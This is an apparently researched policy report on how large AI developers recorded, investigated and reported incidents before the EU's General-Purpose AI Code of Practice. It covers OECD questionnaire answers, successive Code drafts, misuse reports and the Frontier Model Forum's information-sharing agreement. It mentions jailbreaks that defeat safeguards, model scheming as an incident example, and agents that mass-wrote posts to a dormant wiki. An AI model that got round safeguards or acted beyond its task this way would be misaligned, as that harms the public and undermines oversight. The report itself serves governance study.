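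## What companies told governments about incidents

Governments' questions to the largest AI developers covered incidents more directly than the developers' own safety frameworks did. Between 2023 and 2025, companies made voluntary promises to governments and filled in a questionnaire about their practices. From November 2024 they could also comment on three successive drafts of the Code.

The promises and answers companies gave governments, and their comments on the Code, don't prove what the companies did. No authority checked the promises or answers, and companies commented on the Code to change a text that would soon apply to them. An answer is most useful where it describes a specific procedure, because a company takes some risk in publishing a false description.

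### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) quotes two that concern reporting. One is to describe what their systems can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them. The other is to "third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities in their AI systems", in which outsiders report flaws to the company. Neither commitment requires a company to tell the government that its model has contributed to someone's death.

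The companies also promised to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about attempts to get round their safeguards. Such sharing would cover some near misses, but the companies set no deadline and didn't say which attempts were serious enough to pass on.

Before the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including all six whose frameworks were searched in the previous section. The request had nine headings, including information sharing, reporting structures for vulnerabilities and the monitoring of misuse, but none specifically for serious incidents. Some developers also promised British officials "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", as Kolt and colleagues note. A government can use such access to test a model, but it would need another source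 to learn how the model affected people after release.

The United States introduced the first compulsory reporting. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to inform the federal government about the training of very large models, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of adversarial testing. The order initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. None of these categories covered harm that a released model had caused. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

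The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which led to most of the safety frameworks, repeated the promises on information sharing and on vulnerabilities found by outsiders. They otherwise dealt with thresholds and did not mention serious incidents.

Only the G7's October 2023 code of conduct, known as the Hiroshima code, explicitly addressed incidents. One of its eleven actions is for developers to identify and mitigate vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse after release. Another is for them to "work towards" responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents, including with governments. This describes a goal rather than an existing practice, so a company could follow it for years without filing a report.

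### What the OECD asked in 2025

In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how developers were applying the Hiroshima code. Most of the questions on incidents in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* concern internal practice. The OECD asked companies:

- whether they use incident reports, "including reports shared by other organizations, to help identify risks";
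- whether they have mechanisms "to receive reports of risks, incidents or vulnerabilities by third parties";
- how they address vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, including after deployment;
- "Are steps taken to address reported incidents documented and maintained internally?", and if so, how;
- how they share relevant information about incidents with others;
- "Does your organization share and report incident-related information publicly?"

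The form does not define an incident, so each company could decide whether to write about stolen data, abusive users or injured people. The OECD also did not ask how many incidents a company had recorded, how quickly it responded, how long it kept the records or whether it had ever informed a government, so a company could answer every question in full without disclosing any incident.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 19 organisations in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025). Meta did not take part. The OECD's list of submissions shows that Amazon did not file until 31 October 2025, so its "yes" to the question about using incident reports, mentioned in the previous section, came after the Code. The OECD publishes answers without reviewing or verifying them.

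The comparison below is limited to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI wrote out its answers on incidents, while Anthropic mostly referred readers to another document.

### OpenAI described a working process

In its *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 15 April, OpenAI answered a question about internal documentation by saying that it logs and tracks "significant reported incidents" through internal incident response processes. It listed triage and investigation logs, post-incident reviews with root cause analysis and corrective actions, and written lessons that it shares with the relevant teams. It said it also keeps incident records and reviews them during internal audits and when it gathers evidence for ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two widely used information security standards.

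OpenAI's answer is much more detailed than anything in its Preparedness Framework, which said nothing about retaining incident records and provided for reviewing failing safeguards without mentioning root causes. The answer also supports the developers' argument that incident handling belonged in other documents. OpenAI wrote in the present tense and named the kinds of record it produced, so it seems to be describing something that existed in April 2025.

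But it may describe a process for a different kind of event, since auditors for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 look at how a company protects data and systems. A team that keeps records for them would certainly log an intrusion, but might not log a complaint that ChatGPT had given a user dangerous medical advice. The words "significant" and "reported" narrow the process further, so an attack that failed by luck and that nobody outside the company noticed might never enter these logs.

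Elsewhere in the questionnaire, OpenAI said it enters identified risks in a register, assigns each to an accountable owner and tracks it until it is resolved. It said that dealing with incidents and misuse "often requires participation from a number of teams", including research, safety, product, customer support, investigations, security, policy, legal and communications. A complaint to customer support could therefore plausibly reach a safety researcher. OpenAI did not say who decides that an event is serious or how soon that person hears about it, which would matter most under the Code's two-day deadline.

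Outsiders had a form for reporting unexpected or unwanted model behaviour, a bug bounty programme and a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. The form matters most here because a harmed user could use it without finding a technical flaw.

OpenAI was less definite about telling anyone else. It said it shares information about AI-related incidents "when appropriate", through direct contact with customers and partners, public posts about incidents with a broader impact, and "regulatory or legal disclosures, where required". The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents had not yet begun in April 2025, so "where required" committed OpenAI to little reporting of harm caused by a model. The company was more definite about child sexual abuse material, saying it reports confirmed cases to the relevant authorities, such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

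The answers on privacy are also relevant to whether an investigator could later find evidence. OpenAI said it automatically deletes conversations in ChatGPT's Temporary Chat mode after 30 days, so a review that began after that might not be able to examine them unless someone had saved them.

### Anthropic mostly pointed to its Transparency Hub

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appeared on the same day. The company answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks. For nearly every other question on incidents, it referred readers to its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. It cited the hub's section on monitoring after release when asked whether it documents the steps it takes after an incident.

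In the version of the hub dated 28 August 2025, that section does not answer the question. Anthropic (2025) listed ways for outsiders to report problems: a form for security vulnerabilities, private bug bounty programmes, an email address for users with safety concerns, and informal contact with researchers. It then described three channels for staff:

- an emergency alerting and response system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services;
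- a general forum for raising concerns and suggesting safety improvements;
- an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic described how reports come in but did not say whether it keeps a log of incidents, who investigates them or how long it stores the results.

The emergency system is still the best evidence that Anthropic had an escalation route around the time of the Code. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had only promised to develop procedures for certain scenarios, but here it described a channel that employees can use. The description is weaker evidence of earlier practice because it dates from almost four weeks after the reporting duty began. Anthropic could have built the system in that time, though it seems more likely that it already had one.

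The one specific fact about sharing information in Anthropic's answer to the OECD was that, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, it had signed an agreement to make it easier to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances unique to frontier AI. The Forum is an industry body, and if an incident revealed a new threat or vulnerability, a member could share the technical lesson without saying who had been hurt. The hub's section on sharing information about risks mentions government institutes only as partners in testing models.

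Anthropic also listed the related voluntary commitments under each part of the hub. It listed only the Hiroshima code under the section with the reporting channels, which is consistent with the other commitments having little to do with incidents.

The table sets the two companies' answers against the six steps. A dash means that the company gave no relevant detail.

| Step | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, April 2025 answers and August 2025 hub |
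|---|---|---|
| Finding | Behaviour form, bug bounty, vulnerability reports, misuse detection | Disclosure form, bug bounties, safety email address |
| Recording | Triage and investigation logs, risk register | – |
| Escalating | An owner for each risk, but no stated route or time limit | Emergency alerting system for staff |
| Investigating | Reviews with root cause analysis | – |
| Reporting to authorities | "Where required"; child sexual abuse material | – |
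| Retaining | Records kept for audits, no stated period | – |

Before the Code, OpenAI said publicly that it already carried out several of the steps the Code would require, at least for some kinds of incident. The answers don't show that OpenAI handled incidents better than Anthropic, which may have kept equally good records and chosen not to describe them.

### The case for telling governments more

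While companies were making general promises, researchers were proposing how reporting could work. In April 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report incidents in which a system had caused death or serious injury, damage to critical infrastructure, environmental harm, a cybersecurity incident or other concrete harm. Developers would also report near misses and keep records of all safety incidents, including who was involved, the causes and the response.

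Reports on harms would go to governments, other developers and independent experts. To encourage companies to take part, only developers that contributed information would receive it from others. Commercially sensitive details about how a company builds its models would go only to governments.

Part of the argument for including near misses was that public records left them out. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, already held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only tangible harms from released systems. Outsiders can compile that kind of record from news stories, but usually only the developer can report an attempt that a filter stopped or a dangerous output that the user ignored. Kolt and colleagues expected reports of near misses to help other developers improve their safeguards and emergency plans, and to help officials decide what to regulate. They also admitted that governments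 would need new expertise and secure systems to use the reports.

Three of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind or did their work on the paper there. So people inside a leading developer had thought through incident reporting well before the Code, but the paper didn't commit the company to anything. Google did not promise to report incidents in the framework it published ten months later. Another author, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, became a vice-chair of the working group on governance measures, whose part of the draft Code included incident reporting.

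### How the rules changed over three drafts

Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald and other independent chairs drafted the Code and published each version for comment. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* appeared in November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December 2024, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025.

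| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Serious incidents that "originate from" the model; definition left open | The definition in Article 3(49), with a focus on incidents that are easier to identify | The harms in Article 3(49), plus serious cybersecurity incidents | As in the third draft |
| Near misses | Report them to the AI Office | Reporting encouraged | Include known ones in the report on a similar serious incident | Include related patterns from monitoring, such as near-miss data |
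| First report | "Without undue delay" | No fixed number of days; depends on severity and whether the incident is ongoing | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Retention | No period | At least 12 months | At least 36 months | At least 5 years |

The rules on deadlines and record-keeping became stricter, while those on near misses first loosened and then partly tightened again. Suppose someone tries to use a model to attack a hospital's network in January but fails because of a coding error, and someone else succeeds with the same method in March. Under the first draft, the developer would have reported the January attempt separately. In the second, the chairs only encouraged it to do so. Under the third, the developer would have mentioned the January attempt in its report on the March attack if it knew about the attempt. Under the final text, it mentions the attempt if its monitoring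 has found a pattern plausibly connected to the attack.

In November the chairs left the definition of a serious incident open. They asked whether the Code should use the AI Act's definition for AI systems or a different one for models, and when a model counts as having "indirectly" led to an incident. In December they adopted the Act's definition unless the AI Office issued other guidance, but told companies to focus on incidents that were "more feasible to identify". Their examples covered every category of harm in the definition except infringements of fundamental rights, so companies might rarely have looked for unlawful discrimination. After some stakeholders objected, the chairs dropped the passage from the third draft.

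Using the Act's list of harms left some questions of scope unsettled. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes agents that wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. The incident did not fit cleanly into the Code's category of security breaches or its category of serious harm.

The third draft of the Code, in March, introduced all the reporting deadlines at once. Commenters had agreed that the timelines needed clarifying, and some had asked what evidence would trigger a report, so the chairs adapted Article 73, the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems. In the third draft, "grave harm to a person's physical integrity" had a ten-day deadline. In the final text, the deadline is ten days for deaths and fifteen for serious harm to health.

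The chairs said they had received multiple requests for a longer retention period and that stakeholders found 12 months too short. They tripled the period to 36 months in the third draft, and the final text extended it again. The chairs didn't say who made the requests, so the requests can't be attributed to civil society or to any company.

The Code's first draft would have committed signatories to designating staff to handle incident reporting and defining in advance which corrective measures they might take, and when. Some commenters thought that response readiness belonged elsewhere in the Code, and in the second draft the chairs moved it to the part on safety frameworks. This probably explains why METR's sample framework, which was based mainly on the third draft, has a section on response readiness. Commitment 9 of the final Code contains no equivalent.

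### What industry asked to change

The chairs said there was "broad-based agreement across stakeholders" that incident reporting was an important part of the Code. They received 354 responses to their survey on the first draft and 336 on the second, but their summaries of the comments on incidents don't separate companies' comments from those of civil society groups. Two papers in the German parliament's lobby register give more detail on industry's objections.

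*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asks for near-miss reporting to be removed, but names no author. It argues from the position of companies that provide models and refers to how teams work "across large organizations", which is consistent with either a large developer or a trade body representing several. The text alone doesn't show which, so the request can't be attributed to any of the six developers.

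The writer gives two reasons for dropping near misses. First, the scope is unclear and goes beyond the AI Act, which on this reading covers only confirmed incidents. Second, companies have limited resources, including for incident response, and should spend them on events that have actually happened.

The legal argument is partly right. A near miss is not a serious incident, and a duty to report every one separately would have been hard to base on the Act. But Article 55 doesn't use the word "confirmed", and it refers to "relevant information about serious incidents". A failed attempt at an attack could easily be relevant to the same attack when it succeeded two months later.

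The complaint about unclear scope is stronger. If a developer's filters block thousands of requests for malicious code every day, it's hard to say how many of those were near misses. The third draft also covered only "known" near misses, so a company with good monitoring would have had more to disclose than one that barely looked. The final wording about patterns reduces the problem, because a company can summarise related events instead of listing each one. It is unclear whether the chairs changed the wording in response to this paper.

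The cost argument depends on what the writer wanted to remove. In the explanation, the writer recommends ending the obligation to "keep track of, document, and report" near misses, but the suggested amendment would only make reporting voluntary. If companies stopped recording near misses, they would lose information they need for their own investigations. If they still recorded them but didn't have to report them, only the AI Office would lose information.

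*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, also unsigned, does not object to the commitment on serious incidents. It proposes limiting how far developers must monitor their models after release, arguing that such monitoring reaches into other companies' products, raises privacy problems and can conflict with requirements for customers in highly regulated sectors. It says it "would suffice" for developers to receive reports from the companies that build or use AI systems, investigate those reports and act as appropriate.

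This would have affected incident reporting more than it might appear, because a developer that waits for reports learns only about the harms its customers notice, understand and are willing to admit to. A hospital won't report a wrong diagnosis to the developer if it doesn't realise a model contributed to it. The privacy concern is real, especially where a customer's contract prevents the developer from seeing its data, and the Code tries to address it by referring to privacy-preserving logs. But a developer that relied on reports alone would have little evidence when one arrived.

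### What an objection can reveal

These objections may mean that companies lacked the processes in question, and there is some evidence of this for near misses. OpenAI gave the more detailed account of incident records, and even its process covered only significant incidents that someone had reported. A company with such a process would have had to start logging a new class of events, which fits the complaint about resources.

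But a company with excellent logs could make the same objection. Near-miss reports would show a regulator how often safeguards fail, and might later be used in court. The Code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer to write fewer of them. OpenAI's answers to the OECD also fit this explanation, because the company readily described its internal records but was vague about who else would hear of an incident. The paper on the third draft contains a request to keep recording near misses but make reporting voluntary, which suggests reluctance to disclose. It also contains a request to stop recording them, which suggests a missing process or an unwelcome cost.

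Neither paper objects to root cause analysis. The one on the third draft, the first version with fixed deadlines, doesn't object to the two-day deadline for reporting a disruption of infrastructure or to the requirement to keep records for three years. If developers had been far from able to meet these requirements, they would probably have at least asked for more time. They may have been confident in their procedures, or seen little point in contesting deadlines that the AI Act already imposed on high-risk systems. Both papers raise many other complaints, about copyright, trade secrets and external testing, so incident reporting may have been a low priority.

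## Security, misuse and vulnerability reporting that already existed

By August 2025 the large developers already had staff dealing with intrusions, leaked personal data, software flaws, abusive users and images of child abuse. Some of this work left a public record. That record is better evidence than a promise in a framework or an answer to a questionnaire because it shows what staff did. But the companies chose most of what they published, so the record is probably flattering.

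### Security incidents and audited standards

Cybersecurity teams have the longest experience of incident response. A response usually starts with an alert in the company's own network, such as an unfamiliar login or a large transfer of data out of a server. On-call staff check whether the alert is real, rate its severity, contain the intrusion, restore the systems and write up what went wrong.

Two standards shape how technology companies handle security incidents. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that follows it is supposed to plan its response, decide which events count as incidents, preserve evidence and learn from what happened. SOC 2 is an American auditing standard under which an independent accountant examines a company's controls. In the more demanding version, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of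 months. Neither standard sets a deadline for informing a public authority or requires a company to publish its incidents, and SOC 2 reports usually go only to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

OpenAI told the OECD that it keeps incident records for audits under both standards. Anthropic said on its Transparency Hub that independent assessors evaluate its security measures and that it posts their attestations on its Trust Center. These outside checks are rare in incident handling, but they cover data and systems rather than harm caused by a model's answers.

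By August 2025 Anthropic was also certified to ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI systems. The standard's controls include a way for outsiders to report an AI system's adverse effects and a plan for telling users about incidents, which is closer to what the Code requires. But a company can leave out a control if it justifies doing so, and a certificate doesn't show how the company applies the rest.

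### Personal data breaches and the 72-hour deadline

The nearest legal model for serious incident reporting is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Under Article 33, a company responsible for personal data must notify the data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A breach is a security failure that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation.

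The company describes what happened, roughly how many people and records the breach affected, the likely consequences and its response. It can send this information in stages if some of it isn't available yet. It must also document every breach, including those too minor to report, so that the authority can check its decisions. If the breach poses a high risk to people, the company must tell them too.

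Besides the parallel that act legal drew over sanctions, the GDPR and the Code have similar reporting procedures. Under both, the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and the first report can be incomplete. A company with a working GDPR process would already have had someone who knew how to contact a regulator at the weekend, but it would have needed to report a day faster to meet the Code's shortest deadline.

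The harder part of the Code is connecting harm to a model, which has no counterpart in the GDPR. A privacy team can usually find the evidence of a breach in the company's own systems or a supplier's, whereas the evidence that a model harmed someone may be in a hospital or a court file. A privacy team also doesn't have to judge whether a model's answer contributed to an injury. The GDPR goes further than the Code on informing victims. The Code has signatories identify the victims of a serious incident to the European Commission's AI Office, but Commitment 9 contains no duty to inform the victims themselves.

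Article 33 of the GDPR sets no retention period for breach records. Under the regulation, companies should generally keep personal data no longer than necessary, so a team used to deleting data on schedule would have needed new instructions to keep incident files for five years.

### Bounties and user reports

In a bug bounty programme, an outside researcher reports a flaw, and the company's staff reproduce it, judge how serious it is, fix it and pay the researcher. Anthropic ran private bounty programmes through HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes. The programmes covered both vulnerabilities in Anthropic's models and ordinary security vulnerabilities.

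Jailbreak bounties give a company the exact input that defeated a safeguard, which is otherwise hard to obtain after an incident. Under the Code, a root cause analysis should include such inputs. A company that regularly reproduces and fixes jailbreaks would therefore have had some of the skills needed to investigate a real attack. But a researcher who reports a jailbreak normally hasn't hurt anyone, so the company would have no victim and no chain of outside events to document.

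Ordinary users could report harm through OpenAI's behaviour form or Anthropic's safety email address, but neither company published how many such reports it received or what it did with them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes an outside test in September 2025, shortly after the reporting duty began, in which researchers used the account of a 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful ChatGPT responses. Within two weeks, OpenAI had replied to one report, without identifying which one. Staff may have read the others and acted on them without replying, and one small test in September can't establish how the form worked in July. But an investigator who needs dates and evidence from a victim has to be able to write back about a specific report.

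### Misuse reports

A misuse report is a company's public account of users it caught abusing its models. OpenAI began publishing them in February 2024, and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. Google published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* in January 2025, and Anthropic published *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* in April 2025. Meta published regular reports on abuse of its social media platforms but none on abuse of its AI models, according to the Future of Life Institute.

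Misuse investigations start with a suspicious user. Anthropic described automated classifiers that check requests and responses, and tools that summarise large numbers of conversations so investigators can spot patterns. It called its intelligence programme a safety net for harms that its standard detection had missed. Leads also came from other companies. One of the ten cases in the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* began with a tip from Meta about a Chinese influence operation.

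Investigators could reconstruct quite complicated activity. In a case that OpenAI named ScopeCreep, a Russian-speaking malware developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the malware, and abandoned it. OpenAI still connected the accounts, banned them and worked with a code-hosting provider to take down the malware. Reporting the chain of events, the Code's third item, requires this kind of reconstruction.

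The companies knew much less about what happened to the people targeted. Anthropic described four cases. For three of them, which involved stolen passwords for security cameras, a recruitment scam and malware built by a novice, it said it had not confirmed any successful real-world use. In the fourth, a commercial influence operation ran more than 100 fake accounts and engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. OpenAI said it would need information from others to assess how successful a set of fraudulent job applications had been. It rated influence operations on a published severity scale from 1 to 6, which measures how far content spreads rather than whether anyone was harmed.

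Publication was selective and often slow. Anthropic said it had observed other activities that it did not describe. Google organised its report by type of attacker and country, and a spokesperson told TechTarget that the research ran over the course of 2024, so some of the activity was probably many months old when the report came out in January. Google's update (Google, 2025) did not appear until November. A long reporting period suits intelligence reports, because trends are easier to see over a year, but a regulator waiting for news of a particular attack would have waited a long time.

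Companies decided for themselves what to share with governments. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), OpenAI said it shared information about its disruptions to support the efforts of American and allied governments, industry partners and others, but it didn't say which events it would always pass on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) still described sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

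### One scam compared with the Code's nine items

The last case in OpenAI's June 2025 report, Operation "Wrong Number", is useful for comparing misuse reports with serious incident reports because people apparently lost money. The operation, which probably originated in Cambodia, offered high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts, then pressed recruits to pay deposits or fees to unlock larger rewards. An OpenAI investigator happened to receive one of its text messages, which was sent to a seemingly random set of British phone numbers.

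| Item in Measure 9.2 | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Nothing |
| 2. Harm and victims | At least some people paid; no number of victims or total loss |
| 3. Chain of events | A clear account, from the first message to the demand for money |
| 4. Model involved | ChatGPT, with no model version |
| 5. Material on the model's involvement | Sample messages and references to conversations, but no list of the evidence held |
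| 6. Company's response | OpenAI banned the accounts; it didn't say how many |
| 7. Recommendations to authorities | Nothing |
| 8. Root cause analysis | A description of the outputs and requests, but no explanation of why safeguards allowed them |
| 9. Related patterns | The same company names and three-stage method across many conversations; no data on near misses |

OpenAI's account is strongest on how the scammers worked. The root cause analysis is the least developed of the technical items, and the case suggests that a fuller one would have been useful. Most of the requests were for translations of everyday conversation between Chinese and languages such as English, Spanish and Swahili. A filter that checked each request separately would probably have flagged few of them. The underlying problem may have been that nothing connected the requests early enough, but OpenAI didn't discuss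 this.

Some details missing from OpenAI's public account were probably in its files. The company had reasons not to tell scammers which accounts it had found or how. It must have known which accounts it banned, and it very likely knew when they were active. It is also unclear whether the scam would count as a serious incident, since the deposits OpenAI described reached several hundred dollars each and the AI Act requires *serious* harm to property.

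The missing dates matter to outsiders. When the AI Incident Database added an entry based on Anthropic's report on activity detected in March 2025, its editors had to date the incident 23 April, the day Anthropic published the report. Anyone using the database to measure how quickly a developer reacts would get the wrong answer.

### Banned accounts and child-safety reports

Misuse reports describe only a handful of cases, and most are counted in enforcement statistics. Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025. In the same period it received about 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans. It had banned 1.1 million accounts in the previous six months, according to an earlier version of its Transparency Hub.

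These numbers show that Anthropic could detect violations on a large scale, act on them and keep count. They don't show how many of the bans involved serious harm, because Anthropic gave no breakdown by reason, and a ban for running a spam operation counts the same as one for seeking help with a weapon. The fall from 1.1 million to 690,000 could reflect less abuse, weaker detection or better blocking of fake accounts at sign-up.

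Developers reported to an outside body most regularly about child safety. US law requires technology companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs a national CyberTipline. OpenAI said its reports may contain the material itself and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the reports and forwards them to law enforcement. US law also requires companies to preserve the contents of each report for one year.

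OpenAI filed 75,027 such reports between January and June 2025, covering 74,559 pieces of content, according to TechStory. In the same period of 2024, it filed 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content. Reports rose about 79-fold and pieces of content about 23-fold. These increases don't measure the growth in abuse, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or piece of content and also counts supplementary reports. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI filed 126,597 reports, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

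Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025. It described a narrower method, which compares users' uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Comparing its total with OpenAI's can't show which company had the better system, because their products and numbers of users differed.

This channel shows that developers can report individual cases in large numbers when the law requires it and there is an established recipient. The victims are also members of the public. But the process starts when a company finds illegal material or a user endangering a child on its service, and police then investigate the user. Nobody has to work out whether the model's behaviour led to an injury elsewhere.

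OpenAI also had to publish annual reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. The 2025 report, which includes OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, consists of standardised data and an explanatory text. Like the ban statistics, it is published periodically, and a yearly report can't alert anyone to an event within days.

### The agreement to share information between developers

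Until 2025 the largest developers had no common formal arrangement for warning one another about dangerous flaws. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, announced that all its members had signed one. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

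- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

"Threats" here means threats against the models, so a man who uses a chatbot to stalk a former partner wouldn't obviously fit any of the three categories. The Forum also limited the arrangement to major risks to national security and public safety. Participation was voluntary, and companies outside the Forum, such as xAI and Mistral AI, did not take part.

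Before the agreement, the Forum had helped members notify researchers at other firms about published findings, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports. The Future of Life Institute wrote that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear. A year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum did not say how many exchanges took place or describe any of them, so readers cannot check its statement that the information improved members' safety.

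One later use of the Forum has become public, though it concerned the copying of models rather than harm to people. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting when Chinese competitors try to train models on the three companies' outputs, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg.

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't regard the agreement as incident reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes sharing as a continuous exchange that depends on trust, and reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a specific event. The Forum argues that near misses usually belong in voluntary sharing. It warns that companies would share less if joining an exchange could expose them to a legal duty to report.

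That fear is reasonable under the Code. If one member tells another that criminals used the second company's model to break into a bank, the second company's five days begin, because it now knows its model was involved in a serious breach. Exempting information shared this way would protect the exchange, but it would also let a company learn of grave harm from a competitor without telling the AI Office. The Forum also objected to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. The Code largely avoids that problem, because the root cause analysis isn't due with the first report.

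### What companies could reuse

A developer preparing for the Code in the summer of 2025 could have built much of its process from these systems. The table is a judgement about which parts would transfer if the company ran each system competently.

| Step | Parts a company could reuse | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Abuse detection, bounties, user reporting channels | Regular checks of police reports, court cases and news |
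| Recording | Security files, register of data breaches, misuse case files | Entries for the victim, the model version and the safeguards in force |
| Escalating | Security team's on-call rota and severity ratings | Ratings based on harm to people outside the company |
| Investigating | Reviews after security incidents, methods for linking accounts, reproduction of jailbreaks | A way to establish why a model gave a harmful answer and whether it contributed to the harm |
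| Reporting | GDPR notifications, child-safety reports | A contact at the AI Office and rules for deciding what is reportable |
| Retaining | Audit records, one-year preservation of child-safety reports | A five-year rule for all incident material |

These systems would have worked together best in a cyberattack. A misuse team could identify the attacker, a security team could run the response, and lawyers who had handled data breaches could notify the authority. Companies were much less prepared for harm without an attacker, because all these systems were designed to respond to an intruder, a leak, a flaw or a user who broke the rules.

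The death imagined earlier, of a patient whose clinic relied on a drug dose that a model had miscalculated, involves none of these. The security team would have seen no intrusion, the privacy team no lost data, and the misuse team no reason to ban a doctor who asked an ordinary question. No researcher would have claimed a bounty. The clinic might have written to customer support if it realised that the model was at fault. Whether the message reached anyone who could investigate the death would have depended on instructions to support staff, which no developer had published.

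## How outside assessors rated incident reporting

Outside assessors did not settle which developers had procedures for incidents, since most relied on public documents and few looked for incident handling. The main exception is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other powerful technologies. Its index of AI companies has a separate entry for serious incident reporting, and the companies' answers to its survey have included details missing from their safety frameworks.

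### How the AI Safety Index works

The 17 July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the most useful one here because all its evidence predates the reporting duty. The institute's staff gathered public documents and survey answers on seven companies between 24 March and 24 June. They sorted the material into 33 indicators in six domains and gave it to six outside experts on AI research and governance. The experts graded each company from A+ to F in the domains they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

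Serious incident reporting was one of six indicators in the information sharing domain. Reviewers graded the domain as a whole and could weigh the indicators as they liked, so the grades are a poor guide to incident handling. Anthropic got an A-minus even though the evidence sheets that staff compiled for reviewers listed no framework of the company's own for reporting serious incidents. It had done well on other indicators, for example by publishing its system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message). The evidence sheets are much more useful than the grades for assessing incident handling.

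For this indicator, staff looked for systems and commitments to share critical information about "red-line incidents or capabilities" with governments, other developers or the public. Their examples were successful large-scale misuse, near misses, scheming by a model, and capabilities with severe implications for national security. This definition is wider than the AI Act's in that it includes near misses and test results that harmed nobody, but narrower in that large-scale misuse is the only actual harm among the examples.

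The indicator also mostly concerns what a company tells outsiders, so a developer with excellent internal logs and thorough investigations could have almost nothing in its entry. The institute's notes on best practice cover documented procedures for classifying and escalating incidents, but not how long to keep the records.

### What the institute found

The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet of November 2025, prepared for the edition published that December, has "No information found" under serious incident reporting frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It has entries on threshold notifications for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, taken from their safety frameworks, but the institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. The July sheet was much the same, with entries on reporting frameworks only for two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI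 (now Z.ai).

For the Chinese companies, which by November included Alibaba Cloud, staff cited Chinese law. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in 2023, require a provider that finds unlawful AI-generated content to remove it, correct the model where necessary and report it to the authorities. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, require providers to keep records and report harmful content promptly.

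Both sets of rules are triggered by illegal or harmful content rather than by injury. The institute noted that the reporting duty in the Interim Measures is not directly tied to catastrophic events. If a Chinese model gave a clinic the wrong drug dose, neither set would clearly apply. The rules show only what the companies had to do, and the sheet contains no example of a report that any of them filed. The reviewers still commended several practices that Chinese law requires, including incident reporting, according to a repost of the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute's *2025年冬季全球AI安全指数报告* (2025).

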